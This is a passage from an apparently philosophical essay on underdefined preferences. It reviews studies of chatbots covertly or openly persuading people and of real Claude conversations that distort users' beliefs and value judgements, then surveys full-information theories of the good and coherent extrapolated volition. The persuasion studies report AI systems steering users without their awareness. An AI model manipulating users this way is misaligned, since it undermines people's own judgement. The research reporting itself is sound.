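Even a temporary shift can matter if someone makes a decision during it. Suppose the client gives income a weight of 0.48, so she slightly prefers job B, and a conversation raises that weight to 0.52 for ten minutes. If she accepts job A in that time, she will still have accepted it, though the weight may return to 0.48 by evening.

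### Persuasion in the open and by stealth

A larger study tested what happens when a chatbot keeps pressing a political view. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

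Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments which put people straight into persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have one.

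This does not show that hidden persuasion is weak in itself, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and someone who rarely talks to a chatbot about economics would have heard few of its arguments. The two groups probably differed in how much persuasion they received, as well as in whether it was open. A client who asks a chatbot which job to take has already raised the subject, so she would not be protected by its rarely coming up.

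When people do talk to chatbots, the chatbots can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children, so it affected what people did as well as what they said.

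The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI system can produce quickly, because coached human experts could match an AI that the researchers limited to human speed and message length. If so, AI systems change minds at least partly by giving people information, as good advisers do.

### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Experiments assign people to conversations they might never have chosen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the paper came out. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations. In a sample that people also rated, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level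 scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a conversation makes someone's beliefs about reality less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. Value judgements have the potential to be distorted when a user relies on the AI to make moral judgements for them or to tell them what their own values are. The researchers rated this potential as moderate if the user regularly treated the chatbot as the arbiter of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they were a good person, and as severe if the user did so systematically, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

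Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgement. Even at the lower rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 of these daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Users commonly asked the chatbot to judge people in their lives or to say whether they had behaved well themselves, and they seldom challenged its answers.

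The researchers also found signs that distortion had actually happened, affecting beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that the chatbot wrote for them, regretted it and came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgement, but warn that this is not evidence that none occurred. Their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so it would miss users who approved of the change in their values.

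A user whose values change after talking to an AI might not have been harmed, so to count distortions, researchers first need a way to tell them apart from moral learning. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who cares about a forest and comes to believe, after talking to an AI, that economic needs should come first. They count this as disempowering if the person gave in to pressure without being aware of it, whichever direction the AI pushed. They also stress that a person can change their behaviour, or defer to someone else, without being disempowered. But a person who learned how many local families depended on developing the forest, thought about it and changed their mind could end up with the same view.

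Sharma and colleagues say the difference depends on whether the new judgement is true to the person's values, which they describe as deeper guiding principles that each person must discover for themselves. This makes sense for someone whose principles already settle the question. It is less helpful for a client whose weight for income could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, because neither job would go against values she already had. They assume in their definition that there are authentic values to distort, so the rates can't be used to test whether everyone has them.

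### What people notice

Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. This is weak evidence, since a participant could notice that a chatbot was defending the manager and still like it.

Rahman and colleagues asked participants for seven ratings of the chatbots, including how good the responses were and how much participants trusted the chatbots. Together, the ratings did not significantly predict whose values shifted. Rahman and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Most did not notice its influence on their attitudes, and warning them about it did not help. Sharma and colleagues found that, in real use, users gave a higher than usual share of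 approving ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A user's satisfaction with a conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether it has influenced them.

Influence can go unnoticed without being manipulation. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. The Hong Kong chatbot had features of both, because it gave people considerations they could assess but its goal was hidden from them. The thinking partners had no persuasive goal to hide. They may have shifted people's priorities by giving some considerations more space than others, as a well-meaning friend could do without realising it.

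The first premise of the argument for underdefinition is only that how people are asked or advised affects what they come to prefer, even if no one has treated them badly. These experiments support it, most directly those in which people gave away real money. But the effects ranged from 1 percentage point after eight weeks to 21 after one conversation, and the shift in general priorities had nearly disappeared by the next task. A client who discusses two jobs with a chatbot for ten minutes may leave with different priorities without noticing, or her priorities may barely change.

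## What a person would want if fully informed

A client may approve of the new priorities she has after talking to a chatbot, but her approval doesn't show whether the conversation helped her see what she already wanted or changed what she wanted. Many philosophers would compare the new priorities with what she would want if she were fully informed. If there is a single answer to what she would want then, it could be a neutral standard for deciding between the adviser who starts with income and the one who starts with family. The third premise of the argument for underdefinition would then be false.

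Most philosophers who developed this idea were trying to say what is good for a person, which differs slightly from what she really wants. They were subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. The simplest subjectivist view counts the desires she actually has, but people often want things that disappoint them and fail to want things they would enjoy. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the examples of a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and of someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want to, but would love it.

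Subjectivists therefore turned to full-information accounts, which hold that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if fully informed. John Stuart Mill helped inspire these accounts with his test of competent judges. Roughly, the test holds that one option is better for a person than another if they would prefer it, moral considerations aside, when fully acquainted with both. Later philosophers disagreed about what being "fully acquainted" involves.

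### Forecasts, therapy and imagination

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a man who drinks champagne although he knows it will disagree with him. The man has foreseen the consequences but has not "fore-felt" them, so his knowledge does little to weaken his desire. In other cases, the thing a person desires disappoints them once they get it. Sidgwick concluded that if we define good in terms of desire, we must define it as what a person would desire given a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like.

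That definition covers one good thing at a time. For a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick thought it was not enough that the person never regrets what he did, because some conduct changes what people want. A man might live until his death "the life of a contented pig, when he might have been something better". Sidgwick therefore imagined the man comparing all the lives open to him before he starts any of them. The man accurately foresees the consequences of each life, imagines them fully, and lets his present desires respond. Some desires grow stronger and others weaker, and his good is what he would then seek overall.

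By this standard, the client's lasting satisfaction with job A would not prove that she chose well. Sidgwick himself admitted that it was "somewhat paradoxical" to claim that people mean anything as elaborate as this standard when they talk about their good. He found it closer to common sense to add that reason tells us to pursue our good.

Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, though it isn't a method therapists use. A person takes something they want for its own sake and repeatedly confronts that desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Velleman (1988) points out that the information is limited to what is available, so the person need not know everything. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and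 irrational if it would not survive.

Brandt also restricted how the facts could reach the person. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt ruled out the influence of the presenter's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Any of these could bring in someone else's values. The chatbot that secretly pushed people to judge a manager more harshly was not providing cognitive psychotherapy, because it selected its points to move them in one direction.

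It is strange to call a desire rational just because it survives this process, though. Brandt accepted that some desires, learned firmly at an early age, might resist any amount of information, and he counted them as rational. Sennett objects that this makes an alcoholic's desires rational even if he keeps drinking after losing his family and his job. It would also make the smoker's unwanted craving rational. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that information doesn't affect.

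The process might also destroy desires that have nothing wrong with them. Someone who vividly imagines the same meal a hundred times may stop wanting it without learning anything new. Brandt replied to such worries that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* rejects this reply because what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical. Brandt's reply also doesn't distinguish desires that fade because of the facts from those that fade because of the repetition.

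David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis the important condition was imaginative acquaintance, an accurate and vivid sense of what the thing would be like. Sobel explains that Lewis did not require the person to know every truth, since many truths make no difference to that sense. Someone deciding whether to move to the coast would have to imagine the winters properly but would not need to know about the town's drainage system.

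### The traveller and his adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, added an adviser. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. Philosophers often call the resulting person, A+, an ideal adviser. A+ considers what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. Loeb (1995) quotes a similar definition from another of Railton's papers, in which a person's good is what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" from a fully informed standpoint.

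Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is homesick and also dehydrated, though he can't tell that from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed counterpart, knows this. He also knows that clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness, and exactly how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Weighing all this, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

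It matters that Lonnie-Plus is considering what to want in Lonnie's position, not what he wants for himself. Railton points out that a fully informed adviser has no desire for more information, because there is none left to acquire. A leaflet about dehydration would be useless to Lonnie-Plus but could be just what Lonnie needs. If the adviser's wishes for himself set the standard, we would have to conclude that information is of no use to people who lack it.

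Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, who is in the same state but wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. Tad may know how to treat dehydration or may just be lucky, but either way he recovers because what he wanted matched his interests. Believing that it matched would not have been enough, since Lonnie could be just as confident that milk was in his interest.

Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. He compares this to radioactive decay. If an event has a one in five chance of happening, an ideally informed person will estimate its probability at one in five, but the event has that chance because of the laws of physics, not because of the estimate.

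Lonnie's mistake is about means. He wants to feel better and has picked the wrong drink. The person who has never tried pineapple is instead missing information about what an option is like. Idealisation deals well with both problems, and it can sometimes settle a choice that looked underdefined. Suppose that the client has been scoring job A at 3 for family life but then discovers that she could work from home, which raises the score to 5. Job B stays as it was, and *w* is still the weight she gives to income:

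value of A = 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w*

value of B = 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 3*w*

Job A is now better whenever *w* is above one third. Her weight could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, so job A is better at every weight she might have, and nobody has had to persuade her to care more about money. If the two advisers had sent her to different jobs, at least one had left out a fact that mattered. Full information might instead confirm that job A's 3 is correct, and then the choice would still depend on her weight.

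### Why improve the watch?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what entitles subjectivists to make these improvements to a person's desires before consulting them. Suppose you want to know the time and your watch is unreliable. It makes sense to repair it, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right, and there would be no reason to repair it. Subjectivists believe that desires make things good, so they seem to have no reason to improve the desires first.

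Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. They have an obvious reason to count people's actual desires, but those give the wrong results. Idealised desires give better results, but improving desires seems to make sense only if there is an independent truth about what is good, which subjectivists deny.

Enoch can still ask Railton why the response of Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, should count for more than Lonnie's craving for milk. Lonnie-Plus does respond to facts about Lonnie that are already there, but Lonnie's body has countless features, and Railton picks out the ones that matter by how Lonnie-Plus would respond to them.

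As Sobel recounts the argument, Enoch considers several other answers a subjectivist could give. One is that idealised desires match our convictions about what is good for people. Enoch replies that with enough ingenuity we could devise many theories that match those convictions, so we need some further reason to believe one of them. He also suspects that subjectivists start with actual desires and idealise only to fix the mistakes.

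Lewis suggested another answer, which appeals to what people do. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch agrees that we do this, but he thinks the best explanation is that we believe, perhaps wrongly, in facts about value independent of us, and treat informed desire as a way of detecting them.

Enoch concedes that his argument does not count against a revisionary subjectivism, which admits that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers a replacement that keeps the parts worth keeping. Such a theory may have other problems. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams all presented their theories in this spirit. Brandt, for example, openly proposed to replace talk of what is "good" with talk of what people would rationally desire. Enoch's concession therefore exempts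 many of the best-known accounts.

But revision is less useful for finding out what someone really wanted. If a philosopher replaces the client's question with a better-defined one, answering the new question doesn't show that the original had an answer.

### A careful tasting

In his own defence, which does not depend on revising anything, Sobel describes a careful test to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't always affect the same flavour. They might also run the test without anyone knowing which flavour is which. These precautions improve the test because they help her know accurately what it is like to eat each flavour. Nobody needs to believe in a correct favourite that is independent of what she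 likes to accept that they are improvements.

According to Sobel, full-information accounts idealise because a person who wants an option on the basis of a false picture of it in a sense wants something else. The picture can be false because there are already facts about what the option would be like, which are separate from how good it is. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart wants a happy marriage to him, but no such marriage is available. Sobel thinks this is what people ordinarily mean when they say they didn't "really" want something.

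He also doubts that subjectivists chose idealisation to get the answers they already believed in. Critics often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, and someone designing a theory to reach those answers would surely have picked a procedure with more predictable results.

Sobel also denies that actual desires have a special claim to represent the person. Enoch argues that if the point of subjectivism is to connect a person's good to the person, it should look at what she wants now. Sobel replies that if he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, the ice cream is connected to him well enough. Visitors to a town ask locals where to eat without worrying that the desires they form as a result will be alien to them.

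The tasting may be too easy a case, because the taster presumably wanted a flavour she would enjoy from the start, and the test only tells her how to get it. The philosopher Donald Hubin uses this kind of point to defend a theory based on what people already want for its own sake. On his view, someone who is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel replies that Enoch can't rely on Hubin's theory, because Enoch thinks Hubin also owes an explanation of why only some actual desires count. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but the taster still has only one aim, while the client has two and doesn't know how to weigh them.

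Enoch was not persuaded, and *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* returns to the complaint that philosophers who base value on our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting them all. Sobel's reason for privileging informed desires is that they respond to their objects as those objects really are. A critic could still ask why that gives these desires any authority over what is good for us.

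Sobel's reply seems stronger as an account of what someone really wants. The woman who longs for a happy marriage to her sweetheart has good reason to say afterwards that this marriage wasn't what she wanted, even if we can't explain why informed desires determine her good.

### When tasting changes the taster

Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ within a subjectivist theory. Two of these roles diverge when information changes the person who receives it. Idealisation may give her a more accurate picture of the options, or it may change the tastes by which she judges them.

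In the ice-cream test, the taster rinses her mouth with water after trying vanilla and is much the same person when she tries chocolate. Many experiences change a person more lastingly. Sobel gives an example from his own earlier criticism of full-information accounts, in which a person tries to compare all her possible first kisses. After the first few, she can no longer find out what another would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone. Sobel accepts that idealisation loses its main justification to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast.

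Railton also recognised that giving someone the information needed to identify their interests may "perturb" their psychology and change what we were trying to measure. He compared this to the way asking about ordinary preferences affects the answers. He thought the problem called for caution and a theory of such disturbances, but did not by itself justify scepticism. His view is reasonable for Lonnie, who needed water before anyone informed him. It helps less with an underdefined preference, because correcting for a disturbance requires an undisturbed state to work back to.

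Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines a traveller, David, who is as miserable as Lonnie. David has nothing but dull news on the radio and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose full information would turn him into a music fan, and the informed David would want the actual David to go. Zhuang argues that going seems to do nothing for the actual David, who may have no feeling for music at all.

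Railton has a partial answer. The adviser considers what he would want if he were in David's position, with David's present taste in music and patience, so he wouldn't send David to an evening that would bore him. If David would start to enjoy himself after the second song, the festival is like the pineapple. The case is harder if David would come to love music only after months of listening that also changed him in other ways. An adviser could accurately forecast David's life with music and his life without it, but David the fan might prefer the first and David as he is now might prefer the second, without either being mistaken about what the two lives are like.

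The client's case can work the same way. Suppose the original scores are accurate, and she would come to give income a weight of 0.6 if she took job A and 0.4 if she took job B.

| Weight given to income | Value of job A | Value of job B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Whichever job she takes, she will judge it the better one, and she will be right about the hours, the pay and what it is like to be home for dinner. Sobel's reply explains why her picture of each job should be accurate, but not which of the two weights to use. Sidgwick would have her decide with the desires she has today. That works if, once she saw both lives clearly, those desires would fix a single weight. If they would fix only a range, the adviser needs another basis for choosing a weight.

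Railton thought a fully informed adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case each would be equally good for the person. He was more worried that the adviser's wishes might not be definite at all. He answered that we can often say how a small piece of information would change someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns about the milk, and that a long series of such changes might lead to Lonnie-Plus. He admitted that this depends on the order of the changes not affecting the result, which he called a "big 'if'". If the order does matter, a person may have more than one fully informed self.

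## Why there may be no single idealised self

The way the facts are represented, like the order in which a person learns them, could give her several fully informed selves. Velleman objected to Brandt that we can represent the same facts in different ways, and that these can have different effects on what a person wants. Suppose job A would keep the client at the office three evenings a week for 50 weeks a year. She could picture the two weekday evenings she would still have free, or the 150 bedtimes that somebody else would handle. Both pictures are accurate, and both can be as vivid as Brandt wanted.

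She could go through both, but she would still have to decide how long to dwell on each. Anyone who decided for her would introduce the kind of outside influence Brandt was trying to exclude.

### Living every life first

Sobel defended idealisation in 2009, but he had earlier been one of its best-known critics, calling the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). An ideal adviser has to know what each of two lives would be like to say which is better for someone. The adviser could read reports, but Sobel thought people can judge some lives only by living them. A description of religious devotion may mean little to someone who has never felt anything like it.

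So the adviser has to live the lives, but each one changes how she would respond to the next, as with the first kisses. Sobel considered giving her amnesia after each life, so that she would start the next with a fresh mind, and restoring all her memories at the end.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), a post by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, sets out what Sobel thought would go wrong. Suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. A life of quiet faith will not seem the same to an adviser who also remembers decades of unbelief, so she may misjudge it even with every memory intact. The process might also drive her mad. Requiring a sane adviser may not solve this, because perhaps anyone similar enough to the client to speak for her would go mad too.

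Sobel also objected that people's outlooks change as they age, so the client has one informed self at 25 and another at 60, and the two may give conflicting advice. Listening to only one seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one against the other.

A person may not need to live a life in order to judge it. In a comment on the 2013 post, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea. He does not want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the possible lives by his current values, which include concern for the people he might become. This resembles Sidgwick's proposal and makes the amnesia unnecessary, but it helps the client less because her current values are unsettled.

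Sobel also argued, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations we remove by idealising someone are fundamental to how people come to value things. A woman may love her home town partly because she has never lived anywhere else. If we give her the experience of living in 400 other towns, we may learn little about what her home town is worth to her.

### An adviser with no character of its own

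Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, described the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in the outlook of every person we might become. She doubted that anyone could occupy it. Norlin (1995) explains why in a review of her article. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Only a sympathetic person can fully appreciate the first life, and only an obtuse person can fully appreciate the second. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either.

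Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. A good novelist, after all, can write convincingly about a saint and a boor and still know which she would rather be. But she knows because she has a character of her own, and a novelist with a different character might prefer to be the boor. If the adviser needs a character to choose, its advice will depend on which character we give it.

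Rosati also argued that people might not care what their advisers want. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends about their faults. Her adviser must have empathy to understand how the friends feel, and it would want her to be gentler. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what it wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

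Rosati's argument depends on the claim that something can be good for a person only if that person can care about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for this claim and concludes that none succeeds. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count as part of her motivation. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser.

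Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments count only against theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A more modest theory could require her to know everything she is capable of knowing, or something similar. Norlin suspects that Rosati might accept this, since Rosati herself writes about people who are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A modest standard is enough for many decisions. The client needs to know whether job A would let her work from home, and she can find that out without changing who she is.

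It is also unclear how much information is enough. Brandt stopped at the science of the person's own day, but Loeb objected that this would make what is good for someone depend implausibly on when they lived. Loeb thought that two intuitions attract people to full-information accounts: that a person's good must be able to motivate them, and that we learn more about our good as we become better informed. For example, he expected to feel less drawn to becoming a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earned less than philosophers. He concluded that no single theory could satisfy both. A client will probably listen to a slightly better informed version of herself, but that version may be just as torn as she is. A vastly better informed version may have clear views that mean nothing to her.

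### Galaxy Joe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long treated some form of idealisation as his best guess about what makes things valuable. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he argues that without strong assumptions about how people would turn out, idealisation cannot provide the authoritative standard many of its supporters want.

He starts with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in a part of its code reserved for its goals. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that its goal stayed the same. But we wouldn't need to idealise it to find out what it values, because we could read the code.

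Carlsmith assumes that people have no such separate store of values. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealisation is supposed to turn the tangle into something as definite as Clippy's goal. So we can't choose an idealisation procedure by checking that it leaves the person's values unchanged, because on this view the procedure determines what those values are. Carlsmith admits that the assumption is open to dispute, and someone who believed, as Plott did, that people have consistent underlying preferences might reject it.

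The problem gets worse when the idealised self is very different from the actual one. Carlsmith doubts that anything like a human being could hold "full information", so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing around tiny machines, which compute something he can't explain. He says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, but admits that it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have become an alien who merely started out as Carlsmith.

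A smaller change raises the same difficulty. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would now call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. Even if she can predict exactly what she would come to think, she may not know whether to count reading the novel as part of her idealisation. Asking whether the author could have persuaded her of anything at all would not help, because the novel's effect might depend entirely on its content.

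### Three ways to choose a procedure

Somebody has to decide whether the idealisation procedure includes the novel. Carlsmith considers choosing the procedure independently of the person's attitudes, by her current attitudes, or by the attitudes she would have once idealised.

Full information is his best candidate for an independent standard. It prevents mistakes about means, such as Lonnie's craving for milk. Its deeper attraction is that if there are no objective facts about value, someone with all the information has nothing left to discover, and what she values is up to her.

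Unfortunately for the client, the rest includes how to weigh money against family. She may adjust her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together, which philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium. But she then has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. One suggestion is to borrow the standards that work in science, where simpler theories are often closer to the truth. Carlsmith asks why those standards should apply to a subject that, on this view, has no independent truth.

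Idealisation also seems odd for creatures that are very unlike their idealised selves. We could in principle turn an ant into a being with full information, but few people would consult that being to learn what the ant really valued. Carlsmith asks what makes the human case different.

The person's current attitudes may not settle which procedure her idealised self should follow. If she trusts calm reflection more than passion, that suggests her idealised self should reflect calmly. But she may be as torn about how to make up her mind as she is about the jobs, and her opinion of the right procedure might depend on the weather or on what she had read that week. Carlsmith compares her to a group that can't agree on a voting system and decides to vote on it using the best one, even though they disagree about which one is best.

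Even if a person has a clear opinion about how she should reflect, it isn't obvious why that opinion should overrule her other attitudes. Suppose she favours a method of reflection and then discovers that it would make her give up something she cherishes. She could give it up, or she could take this as evidence against the method. If her current view of the method is final, she can't count this as evidence against it, although people often reconsider their methods in this way. And some people would choose terrible methods, such as fixing their beliefs early and never learning anything that might disturb them.

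We might reply that they wouldn't choose those methods if they were better informed. But that appeals to their idealised attitudes, which makes the argument circular. We could idealise the altruist using the procedure her idealised self would choose, but what that self is like depends on which procedure we use. If the procedure includes the novel, she becomes an egoist who is glad to have read it, and if it leaves the novel out, she is an altruist who is glad to have avoided it. Either way, her idealised self approves of the procedure that produced it. Carlsmith points out that someone who brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips could also make him approve of the brainwashing.

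Adding checks to the process may not give us a single idealised self. We could have ten copies of the person think for a thousand years and another ten approve every step, but we could also use a hundred copies or a billion years. If the result of the process makes something valuable, any process we stop at could contain a mistake that a longer one would have caught, and there is no longest one.

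Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose which imagined selves to trust, and that by choosing they help create the standard. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. He still finds it useful to imagine a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see how other people live. He would usually listen if it told him not to do something, but he treats this as advice he can decline.

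### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI that does not depend on its programmers getting a list of moral principles right. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B Fred's volition. The AI would work out what human beings would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

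Yudkowsky did not assume that the answers would agree, even for one person. He describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be hard to use:

- Spread: it could come out in several ways. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle: the person's wishes conflict. Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it, but would complain if he didn't.
- Distance: the result would be hard to explain to the person today, and at the far end he would find it incomprehensible.

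In these terms, the client's extrapolated choice of job has a wide spread. Yudkowsky adds that a person's wish to be better can increase or reduce the spread. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer. But if she is unsure what kind of person to become, that doubt could affect thousands of other choices.

When extrapolations disagree, Yudkowsky's proposal takes into account how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think we should fill our lives with cheesecake now, but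 he would stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's future wishes depend on decisions they haven't yet made, the AI should leave their options open. If the picture is too chaotic, a young AI should ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

He had second thoughts about these rules while writing the paper. He worried that they might make the original design, which he intended only as a starting point, too hard to replace. The design's main task would be to find out what procedure people would prefer, which might be quite different. He accepted that different starting points could lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard, and was fine with that ("okay. Whatever") as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

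That is a sensible attitude for someone designing a machine. Muehlhauser and his co-author draw the same distinction when they apply the proposal to a single person. They argue that a philosopher who defines a person's good needs a plausible answer in every case, while an AI only has to learn her values accurately enough. They suggest simulating versions of her from different ages and paths of development, and letting some of them vote and trade. Each version lives only one life, so none has to forget one life before experiencing another. But then no version can compare all the lives, and someone has to choose which versions get a vote. If most of her possible lives would drive her insane, a random selection could give insane versions most of the votes.

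Other critics doubt that extrapolation and agreement are compatible. According to *CEV*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, people's views differ much more about distant ideals than about immediate practical matters, so agreement gets harder the further we extrapolate. One reader suggested combining people's wishes first and extrapolating afterwards, which might give a different result. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* attributes the problem to the lack of a theory of what makes someone capable of becoming wise. Without one, we can predict how a person would change, but we can't tell which changes to trust.

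### Approving one small step at a time

The altruist can't trust the egoist she would become, but she might trust a version of herself who had slept well and had a free afternoon. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested idealising people through "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The rested altruist would be better placed to choose the next improvement, and the person who resulted would choose the one after that. People would have to defer to galaxy Joe only if a long series of increasingly wise people had recommended it.

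This rules out sudden conversions, but small changes can still add up to different results. Suppose the client starts with a weight of 0.5 for income, the middle of her range, and hears ten true and relevant considerations, five for caring more about income and five for caring more about family. Each one moves her weight by 0.02, or by only 0.01 if it goes against the way she is already leaning. She approves of any change this small that has a good reason behind it. One adviser presents the income considerations first, and another starts with family.

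| Stage | Weight for income, income first | Weight for income, family first |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After five considerations | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After all ten | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Job A ends up ahead by 5.75 to 5.35 with the first adviser, while job B ends up ahead by 5.65 to 5.25 with the second. The client heard the same ten considerations from both advisers and approved of every step.

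A defender of small steps could say that the client is biased because she discounts whatever goes against her leaning. If every consideration moved her by 0.02 in either order, she would finish where she started, at 0.5, and the jobs would tie at 5.5 each. But discounting may not always be a bias. A woman who has come to care deeply about her evenings at home is hardly making a mistake if the offer of a company car excites her less than it once would have. To call it a mistake, we need a view about how far people's commitments should affect their response to new considerations, and the two advisers could reasonably disagree about that.

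We could also require each step to satisfy the client on the other route. That might keep the two from diverging, but possibly only because neither could take any steps.

Christiano thought small steps would be useful for fixing the most obvious and urgent problems, such as danger or destructive conflict, but would soon become less useful after that. He did not offer them as a definition of what is good. He thought that even simple steps involve value judgements, and that different processes could balance a person's conflicting desires differently. Carlsmith agreed that a person might reasonably defer to someone produced through small steps.

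### How much agreement is enough

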